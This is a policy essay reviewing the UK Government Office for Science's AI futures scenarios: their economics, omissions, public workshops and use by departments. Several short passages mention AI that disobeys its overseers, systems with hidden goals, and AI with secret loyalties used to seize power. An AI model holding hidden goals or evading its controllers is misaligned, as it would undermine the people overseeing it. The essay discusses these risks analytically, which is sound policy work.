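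The Government Office for Science has also changed its view of how a slowdown would affect safety research. In the 2023 scenario, researchers use the extra time to make breakthroughs. In "Slow Burn", its 2026 successor, cuts in investment hold their work back. Both effects are plausible, because slow progress gives researchers more time but may leave them with less money. The office did not explain why it now expects the shortage of money to matter more.

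"AI Disappoints" also warns about firms that stop calling their products AI because the term has a bad name, which GO-Science said "could make them more difficult to regulate". For example, a lender might use a model to reject loan applications and call it "our scoring process". Rejected applicants wouldn't know there was a model to complain about, and a regulator looking for AI might not find it.

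Parts of this idea are old. The journalist John Markoff reported in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" when the field's reputation was at its lowest. In 2016 a panel convened by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence warned that public fear could drive AI underground and impede work on its safety. GO-Science may have been the first to say that a commercial failure could have a similar effect on regulation. But this adds little, and lawmakers can avoid part of the problem if they define AI by what a system does rather than what its maker calls it.

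They would still need to find the systems. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. Researchers who checked 391 employers found audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have used such a tool, but outsiders had no way to tell. This is fairly good evidence that the risk is real, even without a collapse in AI's reputation. The warning is missing from the 2026 edition.

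GO-Science also asked whether misuse, accidents or job losses might "stoke a public backlash against the technology". For example, a hospital might drop software that finds tumours because patients have read about a scandal involving a different system. AI ethics had already covered this risk in 2018, when Luciano Floridi and colleagues warned that fear, ignorance or misplaced concern could lead a society to underuse AI, and counted the lost benefits as a harm. British officials also already knew the problem from genetically modified crops.

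### Who keeps the money when AI replaces workers?

In "Transformation Economy", the Government Office for Science combines mass unemployment with "profits largely accruing outside the UK". British firms pay American companies for AI and rent computing power from European data centres, while the government collects less income tax and spends more on welfare.

An example with invented numbers shows how the losses interact. Suppose a British firm employs 100 people at £40,000 each and replaces them all with AI. Fifty find other work at £30,000, and the other 50 each receive £10,000 a year in benefits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 25%. The firm's sales do not change, and the AI supplier's whole fee is profit.

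| £ million a year (invented) | Before AI | British supplier, £3m fee | Foreign supplier, £3m fee | Foreign supplier, £1m fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Added profit in Britain | 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Total British income | 4.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Tax minus benefits | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If a foreign supplier receives a £3 million fee, British income falls by £1.5 million and the government loses five-sixths of its net revenue. If a British company receives the same fee, national income rises by £1.5 million. But British ownership of the AI companies would not prevent the government's loss, which occurs in all three cases because it taxes profits less than wages and has to support the unemployed.

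The price of AI matters as much as the supplier's nationality. If the foreign supplier charges only £1 million, Britain as a whole gains, because the firm keeps most of the savings. This creates a tension in the scenario, where AI is "substantially cheaper" than a human worker but most of the profits still go abroad. Foreign ownership of British firms could explain some of the outflow, since overseas investors held about 58% of the shares in quoted UK companies at the end of 2022, according to the Office for National Statistics. The two dominant suppliers could also raise their prices once customers depended on them. The Government Office for Science gives no figures for how the money divides between suppliers, owners and customers, so officials can't tell which of these matters most.

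The example leaves out the scenario's fall in consumer spending. It also leaves out lower prices, which would help British consumers if competing firms passed on their savings.

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor who once ran Google China, had already described this combination in *The New York Times* in June 2017. Lee expected AI to eliminate many jobs while most of the money went to American and Chinese companies. He thought other countries would be unable to tax those companies to support their unemployed, and might become economically dependent on whichever country supplied their AI.

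Economists developed the argument before 2026 too. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that AI could reverse poorer countries' gains from trade, because it saves labour and favours a few dominant firms. Safety researchers had come closest in 2020, when they proposed that AI companies share any enormous profits. GO-Science's 2026 reviewers included Korinek and Danny Buerkli of the Windfall Trust, which works on how to share the gains from AI.

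GO-Science contributed by applying the idea in detail to a rich economy that depends on services. It reports that AI could do or assist with tasks in around 70% of British jobs, compared with 60% across advanced economies. Britain might therefore suffer more than its neighbours, though a job in which AI can help with some tasks will not necessarily disappear.

### Access for allies

A country that depends on foreign AI might also lose some freedom to set its own policies. For some countries in "Transformation Economy", "continued access to the most advanced systems is shaped by broader geopolitical alignment". The Government Office for Science goes further in "Take-Off", where even America's closest allies wait months for limited access. A British government in that position might drop a tax on American technology companies to stay on good terms with Washington, even if Washington had made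 no threat.

Britain has been through something similar with nuclear weapons. In the 1943 Quebec Agreement, the United States and Britain agreed to develop the bomb together. Congress cut off most of the cooperation in 1946, and the two countries did not fully restore it until 1958. In safety writing, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* used the Quebec Agreement as a model for an alliance to build superintelligence.

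The risk had also been part of American policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced chips, with Britain in the most favoured. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. GO-Science was therefore describing a risk that officials in several departments would already have had to consider.

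In all its high-adoption scenarios, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) assumes that Britain "maintains access to these models", which it states only in an annex. That assumption leaves out the most damaging version of the risk, in which hospitals and banks come to rely on American AI and then lose it. GO-Science mentions that tighter American restrictions are possible in the 2030s, but officials have no 2030 scenario for testing a plan to cope without the leading systems.

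### Could safer AI cost more jobs?

"Secure AI systems are likely to be given greater access and autonomy", the Government Office for Science wrote in a table of links between its uncertainties. They would need less supervision, so they would displace more workers. Suppose an insurer uses AI to decide 10,000 claims a month. If the AI gets one decision in 50 wrong, the insurer may pay staff to check every claim. If it gets one in 5,000 wrong, they may check a sample of 500, and 95% of the checking work disappears. (These numbers are invented too.)

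Each part of this argument is familiar. Psychologists have long studied how trust affects people's reliance on machines, and Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley reviewed that work in 1997. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks. Korinek and Avital Balwit pointed out in 2022 that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm other people. Safety researchers have debated whether making AI more obedient mainly makes it easier to sell.

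None of these works seems to say that success in AI security would increase unemployment. If it would, a department that pays for better security could add to another department's welfare bill, and the two ought to plan together. Because of that consequence, this combination of security and unemployment may be new.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) gave no source for the claim and made little use of it. Two of its scenarios have equally capable AI, and the one with more secure AI, "Augmented Growth", displaces fewer workers, which is the opposite of the claimed effect. In "Take-Off", employers replace people on the largest scale even though the leading AI is the least secure of all. GO-Science has reasonable explanations for these scores, such as laws that keep people in charge, but none of its scenarios shows better security causing job losses.

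The effect could also be small. Employers may replace people with unreliable AI if it is cheap enough, and customers may insist on dealing with a person however reliable the AI becomes. So far this interesting idea is only a sentence in an annex, but economists could test it by comparing similar firms before and after their AI systems became more reliable.

### What did the public notice?

The most useful comment in the first edition may have come from a member of the public. GO-Science commissioned the research company Thinks to discuss the 2023 scenarios with 32 people in three locations. Each person attended one workshop in person and one online. Participants discussing "AI Disrupts the Workforce" were confused about how the economy could grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend.

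GO-Science had listed higher tax revenues and better public finances among the opportunities in that scenario. The workshop participants spotted a problem that the experts had left out. The writer Martin Ford had already devoted much of a 2009 book to it. GO-Science reversed its position in the 2026 successor scenario, "Transformation Economy", but nothing published shows that the workshops prompted the change. The 2026 report cites a 2025 economics paper on the point.

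The experts had already covered most of the participants' other concerns, including crime, inequality and people losing skills they would need if AI failed. The participants' fear of losing social connections resembles one of the 2023 wildcards, in which people turn to AI for company and cooperate less with one another. But participants added that AI might make people more efficient without improving their lives, because of habits such as exercising too little or putting profit first.

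Their preferences differed more from the government's than their predictions did. Of the five scenarios, they preferred "AI Disappoints", because it was the least frightening and people still had jobs. They wanted useful AI, but would accept less capable systems in return for safety. This weakens the case for treating public backlash as a risk, because if people understand what benefits they are giving up and still prefer caution, they have chosen to forgo them.

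The findings need some caution because 32 people can't represent the country, and GO-Science admits the exercise was smaller and faster than it would have liked. The scenarios also emphasised risks, although participants had expressed more concern than excitement before seeing them. The researchers defined "constraints" on AI to include stronger laws and limited access to data and computers, so it's unclear which kind participants wanted when they supported constraints. The 2026 report describes no new exercise of this kind.

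### What is missing, and what gets only a mention?

| Subject | 2023 scenarios | 2026 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to seize power | Absent, though technology companies come to rival states in one wildcard | Absent, though an American partnership holds "extreme power" |
| People gradually lose influence | Dependence on AI and loss of skills | Several brief mentions, at least one with a source |
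| AI systems have moral status | A wildcard about activists | Part of a sentence, with no source |
| The UK government misuses AI | A brief mention of concern about surveillance | Nothing specific to the UK |

**Seizure of power.** Anyone planning a coup has needed soldiers, police and officials to obey, and enough refusals could stop it. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI could remove this protection by doing their work. A leader could then rely on systems trained to obey, perhaps with secret loyalties. "Take-Off" includes many of the conditions for this. Its American partnership directs "millions of the most intelligent AI 'remote workers'" and makes the most important decisions about buying weapons. The Government Office for Science describes in detail what happens if the AI disobeys the partnership, but says little about what the partnership might do with AI that obeys.

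In "Transformation Economy", managers override AI less and less, "gradually eroding human influence over decision-making". The office also says that people could become disempowered even if AI stays secure. It cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report for the idea that people could gradually lose control by handing over decisions. It does not cite the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, which explains this much more fully.

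Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI supplies the labour and the revenue, governments have less reason to listen, even if every AI system does as its owner asks. GO-Science's scenario "Transformation Economy" already includes mass unemployment and falling income tax revenue. GO-Science says these changes may require a new "social contract", but it describes the old one as an exchange of labour for resources, which leaves out political influence. Governments with other sources of revenue do not always stop listening to citizens. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy, although its democracy was well established before the oil arrived. Still, GO-Science could have added this risk to the scenario without changing its events.

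The scenarios leave out two risks concerning the moral status of AI. People could mistreat AI systems in very large numbers if some can suffer, or might make sacrifices for machines that feel nothing if they can't. In a 2023 wildcard, a movement forms to protect AI, and others come to believe that AI is manipulating the activists. In "Take-Off", some people argue for AI rights "on the basis of machine consciousness". In both cases, GO-Science treats the subject as a source of conflict between people.

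Serious research on AI consciousness was available. In August 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assessed AI systems against criteria from leading scientific theories of consciousness. They concluded that no current system was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met many of the criteria. The British government also had relevant experience. After an expert review of the evidence, it included octopuses, crabs and lobsters in a 2022 law on animal sentience, although scientists were still uncertain what those animals feel.

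Neither the 2023 nor the 2026 report describes a British authority misusing AI, though British authorities have already caused harm with much simpler systems. In August 2020 alone, ministers abandoned a formula that had lowered nearly 40% of teacher-assessed A-level grades in England, the Home Office stopped using a visa-sorting tool that took nationality into account, and the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully. More capable AI could let officials make such mistakes faster, or let a malicious minister monitor critics. The 2023 report mentions growing concern about public surveillance, and the 2026 report warns in general terms that automated decisions could reduce accountability.

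The UK government admitted some gaps in its 2023 risk paper, saying that more work on social science, public trust and energy use would complement it. None of the four subjects in the table is on that list.

### Does the policy rule hide the British state?

GO-Science's rule against including new British policy probably contributes to the last omission. Because the government can take no new action in the scenarios, it appears mainly as a source of help that has not yet come.

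But the rule can't fully explain the omission. A department could use AI under its existing powers to improve a service, but it could also harm people, for example with a system that wrongly cut off their benefits. Both would have fitted the rule. The Government Office for Science included the improvements. In both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", citizens benefit from "transformed public services", including better health care.

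The office might also hesitate to publish a story in which a future prime minister uses AI against the public, because it advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet. No published evidence shows that this influenced the choice. The Canadian think tank that worked with the Privy Council Office did include a scenario about global tyranny, with a non-Canadian tyrant, but it published the report under its own name.

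Officials can partly correct for this when they test a policy. They can use the grid that GO-Science supplied in 2023 to consider who would suffer from a proposal in each scenario. If a department wanted to combine tax, benefit and travel records so that AI could detect fraud, officials using the grid might notice that the system would wrongly accuse some groups more often than others. They would be less likely to notice that a future minister could search the same records for political opponents, because they would have to think of that possibility themselves.

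### Is brevity a good excuse?

GO-Science has a practical reply to all these complaints. It wrote in 2023 that if it described every use, misuse and experience of AI in detail, "the scenarios would no longer be useful for policymakers". The 2026 edition does not claim to be exhaustive either. This is a fair defence of leaving out AI's moral status, which few departments would know what to do with. Officials are also more likely to use five short scenarios than fifty, and departments can write their own versions for the subjects they cover.

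The defence is weaker for seizure of power and misuse by the state, because the reports' readers include the people best placed to prevent them. Space was also less tight than the defence implies. In 2026 the Government Office for Science printed almost the same long description of AI's abilities in "Slow Burn", in "Open Frontier" and again in an annex. The 2023 edition had room for neglected dangers in its list of ten wildcards, each only a few sentences long. The office could have covered an AI-assisted coup that way in 2026, but the new edition has no list of wildcards, only three examples of possible shocks.

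## How have officials used the scenarios, and did it change decisions?

Officials have read GO-Science's AI scenarios and discussed them in workshops, and the health department has rewritten some of them for its own field. It is much less clear whether the scenarios have changed any decisions. In its 2026 report, GO-Science encouraged departments to use them but named no policy that a department had adopted, dropped or altered as a result.

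Officials can use a scenario in four ways that are easy to confuse: reading it, working with it in a workshop, putting something from it into a document, or making a different decision because of it. An attendance list can show that a workshop took place, but showing that a scenario changed a decision requires knowing what the official would have decided without it.

### The 2023 summit

When the UK Government announced three papers for the AI Safety Summit, it listed GO-Science's last. It mentioned "a range of potential scenarios" in one line but named none of them. It also said the papers were meant to inform discussion and did not represent government policy. The announcement shows that delegates had the scenarios a week before they met, but it gives little evidence that the scenarios influenced decisions.

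The summit's main text was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed on 1 November 2023. Its signatories and GO-Science both described frontier models as ones that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They probably both took the wording from the department organising the summit, which had published that definition in September, along with its choice of misuse and loss of control as the main subjects. The declaration warns of "catastrophic" harm but doesn't mention existential risk or any of the five scenarios.

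Comparing published texts would miss any influence through drafts and conversations. The Government Office for Science did its research between April and September 2023, so ministers and summit staff could have seen early versions. However, Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June, before that research was finished. He announced the AI Safety Institute on the day the government launched the papers, and built it from an existing taskforce.

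The main discussion paper more plausibly shaped a later document, the government's February 2024 response to its consultation on AI regulation. The paper sorted risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and the response used the headings societal harms, misuse and autonomy.

### Eighteen months to publish

The government published the five stories in October 2023 but did not publish the full report, which covers the method, public workshops and instructions for use, until 28 April 2025. It did not explain the delay in its list of updates.

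The 2024 general election may be part of the explanation, since departments publish little during a campaign. The new government then commissioned an AI plan centred on economic growth, and five mostly grim scenarios may not have suited it. Both explanations are guesses, and the election can't explain the nine months after it.

The delay left parts of the instructions out of date. To help officials plan backwards from 2030, the Government Office for Science supplied a timeline with columns for now, next year, 2025, 2027 and 2030. The columns were in order in 2023, but by the time outsiders received the timeline in 2025, "next year" meant 2026 and belonged after the 2025 column. Each scenario also listed turning points in 2025, and a third of that year had already passed.

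Officials may not have had to wait for the report, since GO-Science could have circulated it inside government. In that case the delay mainly affected outsiders, who could not check the method while departments were using the results. If departments had to wait too, they had the full report for less than 14 months before GO-Science replaced it.

### "Used widely across government"

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) said the first scenarios "have been used widely across government and are in regular demand", but it did not say how many departments had used them or for which policies. GO-Science has an obvious interest in its work being popular, though it is also the body most likely to know who asked for help. It keeps some of its futures resources inside government, so the public record may understate how much officials use them.

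Some of the available evidence shows only that people read the scenarios. Whittaker's *Policymaking for Frontier AI in 2030* summarised the first full report for a law firm's clients and suggested it could help with planning. Londonderry's chamber of commerce did the same for local businesses with the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios. The 13 government bodies in the 2026 workshops were helping to write the scenarios, not applying them to a policy.

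Government risk documents are more likely to show the scenarios' influence. The National Risk Register listed AI as a chronic risk in August 2023, two months before the scenarios came out, so the published scenarios can't have prompted that classification. The first full analysis of chronic risks followed in July 2025. The UK government says the Cabinet Office and GO-Science worked together on the approach to that analysis, which gave GO-Science a direct way to bring in its AI work. Because GO-Science was involved, any resemblance between the analysis and the scenarios would not be independent evidence that other officials found the scenarios useful.

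GO-Science influenced a House of Lords committee report without using the scenarios. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser and head of GO-Science, told the committee in late 2023 that there were no agreed warning signs for catastrophic risk from AI. The committee used this evidence in its February 2024 report on large language models, and asked the AI Safety Institute to urgently publish an assessment of such signs. GO-Science tells users of its scenarios to ask how they would know which future was approaching, but leaves them to work out what to measure.

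The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, needs the scenarios less than most departments do, because it can test what AI models do. The clearest influence has been the institute's on the scenarios, since it supplied data and a team member for the 2026 edition.

Some officials have written scenarios of their own. In *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, described four futures that differ in how capable AI agents are and how many people use them. It based its analysis of privacy problems on these futures, so the scenarios clearly shaped the document, but it stressed that the result was not official guidance. In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, the head of a Cabinet Office foresight team sketched three scenarios for the future of government analysts. GO-Science wants its own scenarios to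 be a "shared baseline" for the whole government. That could still be useful, because departments that plan for different futures may make conflicting plans.

### Backcasting, stress testing and shocks

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) recommends three exercises adapted from its *Futures Toolkit*. Suppose the NHS wants AI to read most X-rays by 2030 and has to decide how to buy the software.

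**Backcasting** means choosing a preferred future and working back to the present. For example, the NHS might want patients in 2030 to get same-day results and hospitals to be able to change supplier within a month. At least two suppliers would then need approval by 2029. By 2028, hospitals would have to store images in a format any supplier could read, so the NHS would have to require that format in the contracts it signs in 2027. The planners control those contracts but can only influence whether a second company wants to sell in Britain.

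In the first edition, GO-Science also suggested choosing outcomes to aim for within each scenario, instead of a single ideal future. This approach suits the X-ray plan better because the NHS can't control how fast AI improves.

To stress-test a plan, GO-Science asks what would help or hinder it in each scenario, whether it would have succeeded by 2030, who would lose from it, and what officials should change now. In "Slow Burn", for example, public hostility might stop hospitals from using software they had already paid for. In "Open Frontier", hospitals might find that open-weight models do the job for less. In "Transformation Economy", one of the two dominant suppliers might raise its prices.

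Users fill in GO-Science's grid with words. Analysts can add numbers without assigning probabilities by calculating "regret", which is how much more an option costs in a given scenario than the cheapest option in that scenario. The table gives invented ten-year costs in millions of pounds.

| Contract | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Largest regret |
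|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years, no exit | 130 | 140 | 100 | 100 | 125 | 40 |
| Ten years, with an exit clause | 110 | 115 | 110 | 115 | 115 | 15 |
| Renewed every year | 105 | 100 | 120 | 170 | 130 | 70 |

The ten-year contract with no exit does worst in "Open Frontier", where hospitals pay £140 million for something they could have had for £100 million. Yearly renewal does worst in "Transformation Economy", because the supplier can keep raising the price. The contract with an exit clause is cheapest only in "Take-Off", where hospitals need to leave a system they no longer trust, but it never costs more than £15 million above the cheapest option. A cautious planner would therefore choose it. The weakness of this way of choosing is that the answer depends heavily on which scenarios are in the set.

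**Shock testing** means adding a sudden event to a scenario. GO-Science distinguishes policies that might fail, trends that might stop, and events that nobody expects. For example, a safety check might approve a software update that misses fractures, the supplier might leave the British market, or a cyberattack might disable the software in every hospital on the same night. The planners then ask how well they could respond in each scenario. In "Open Frontier", attacks are more likely but replacement suppliers are easier to find.

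Specific shocks are a better test. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank with its own AI scenarios, used as one of its models a RAND study that ties technical breakthroughs to particular military and geopolitical events. GO-Science's three examples are much vaguer. One is that large technology companies might fall behind. GO-Science repeated all three in 2026 almost word for word from the first edition.

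### What did the health department do?

The Government Office for Science's 2026 report describes only one case in detail, that of the Department of Health and Social Care. The department worked with the new scenarios, so the case does not support the claim that departments used the first ones widely. The department must have started from drafts, because the case study was published in the same document as the finished scenarios. It had also taken part in the workshops that produced them, and two of its officials supplied the account.

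In the first phase, the department took highly capable AI as given and rewrote the other factors to suit health and social care.

| Factor | GO-Science's question | The health department's version |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How fast will AI improve? | Assumed to be high |
| Access | Who will develop the best AI, and who can use it? | Can the system deploy AI at scale, and what will it then depend on? |
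| Security | Will AI stay under human control, and how well can attackers exploit it? | Can governance manage the risks without making Britain less competitive? |
| Adoption | How widely will people use AI, and with how much autonomy? | Will using AI build British capability or lock the system into a supplier's platform? |
| Cooperation | Will countries work together? | Will Britain build or buy its AI, and can it influence international standards? |
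| Job displacement | Will AI replace workers or help them? | Not listed |

The change to security matters most for the AI safety community's concerns. GO-Science asked whether people could control AI systems, while the department asked whether regulation could avoid holding Britain back. Systems with hidden goals are much more relevant to the first question. The department kept "Take-Off", so it may have considered such systems anyway, but an official working from its list of factors would have little reason to do so.

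In the second phase, the department chose "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", and extended each further into the future under more extreme conditions. It examined how each would affect the health and care systems, patients, staff and equity. Considering staff brought jobs back into the analysis, although they are missing from the list of factors. The department also compared how ready Britain would be in each future, who would capture the value, and how well the country could compete.

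It is reasonable to assume that AI will be capable, given how much it has improved since GO-Science wrote the scenarios. But the two scenarios the department dropped, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", are also the only ones in which public attitudes specifically discourage using AI in healthcare. Patients could object to very capable AI too, and GO-Science warns that adoption may be low even if capability is high.

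Leaving out scenarios can also change a decision. If the NHS dropped the same two scenarios from the X-ray example, the largest regret for the ten-year contract with no exit clause would fall from £40 million to £10 million. The largest regret for the option with an exit clause would stay at £15 million, so the cautious planner would now sign the contract without one.

In the third phase, the department interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, people in the AI sector and other officials. It asked them whether the scenarios were believable and complete, and what opportunities and threats they might bring. Analysts removed names from the transcripts, grouped the answers by theme and used them to refine the scenarios.

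The department produced a new set of scenarios for health and care. It also intended to stress-test its current strategies and find actions that would work in several futures. However, the published account doesn't say which strategies the department tested, what failed, which actions it found, how many interviews it held or whether ministers saw the results. The department may have good reasons to keep unfinished policy advice private, but readers can't tell from this case whether the method works.

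### Does government foresight change policy?

Research on foresight about other subjects suggests that it sometimes changes decisions, though the evidence is mostly weak. Researchers can rarely compare a government that used foresight with an otherwise identical one that didn't. They usually interview participants, who may remember the exercise as more important than it was.

Shardul Phadnis and colleagues avoided some of this problem in field experiments published in 2015. They asked freight transport planners to judge long-term investments before and after working with scenarios. After using a single scenario, the planners tended to rate an investment more highly if it did well in that scenario. After using several, more of them preferred flexible options, such as buying land now and deciding later what to build. This supports GO-Science's advice to use the whole set, but the researchers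 measured the planners' opinions, not what their organisations later built.

In a 2009 review of scenario planning in public policy, Axel Volkery and Teresa Ribeiro found that it helped governments more with framing problems and setting agendas than with choosing between options. This suggests that scenarios would be more useful for preparing a summit discussion paper than for deciding on a hospital contract.

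Some of the best evidence of influence comes from GO-Science's older projects. In 2004 it estimated that, in the worst of its scenarios, yearly flood damage in Britain could rise from about £1 billion to around £20 billion by the 2080s. The government drew on the work in its new flood strategy, and later spent more on defences. It helped that a minister in the department responsible for floods sponsored the project, and that the Treasury could compare the damage estimates with the cost of defences. But serious floods in 2000 and 2007 would have pushed ministers the same way.

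The office's 2007 report on obesity had an even more visible effect. Three months later, the government published a £372 million obesity strategy that cited it. But strategies often achieve little. Dolly Theis and Martin White examined 689 obesity policies that governments had proposed for England between 1992 and 2020. Only 8% met all seven of their criteria for a policy that was easy to implement, such as having a budget and a responsible body.

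In a 2021 study for GO-Science, the School of International Futures compared how eight other countries organise foresight and emphasised demand from senior leaders and links to routine policymaking. The study did not measure the effects of these systems, so it is more useful as advice than as proof. The AI scenarios clearly have the chief scientific adviser's support, but it is harder to tell whether budget holders have to consider them in spending decisions.

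### What would officials have done without them?

Officials also heard about the dangers of AI from many other sources. The heads of leading AI companies warned Sunak about existential risk in May 2023, five months before GO-Science published its scenarios. Ministers also had the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, which drew on intelligence and gave probabilities. In May 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) published the first international scientific report on AI safety, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a call by the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

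The AI Security Institute probably competes most strongly with the scenarios for ministers' attention, because it can tell them what a particular model did in a test last month, while GO-Science can only describe what a model might do in 2030. If the government tightened its rules on frontier AI, the scenarios' contribution would be very hard to separate from these other influences, and probably small.

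The scenarios are more likely to make a difference in departments that don't specialise in AI. Company executives and safety researchers rarely say much about how a hospital should write its X-ray contracts. A health official might never read their work, but could still spend an afternoon in a GO-Science workshop. Other public bodies can produce such material themselves, as the ICO did, though a small policy team may not have the staff or time.

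GO-Science could measure fairly cheaply whether the scenarios change decisions. It could ask 40 policy teams to record which option they preferred, pick half of them at random for a scenario workshop, and ask all 40 again a month later. After a year it could check which options the departments had funded. With so few teams, only a large effect would be clear, and some officials might not want a written record of having changed their minds. But even a rough result would be more informative than the fact that the scenarios are "in regular demand".
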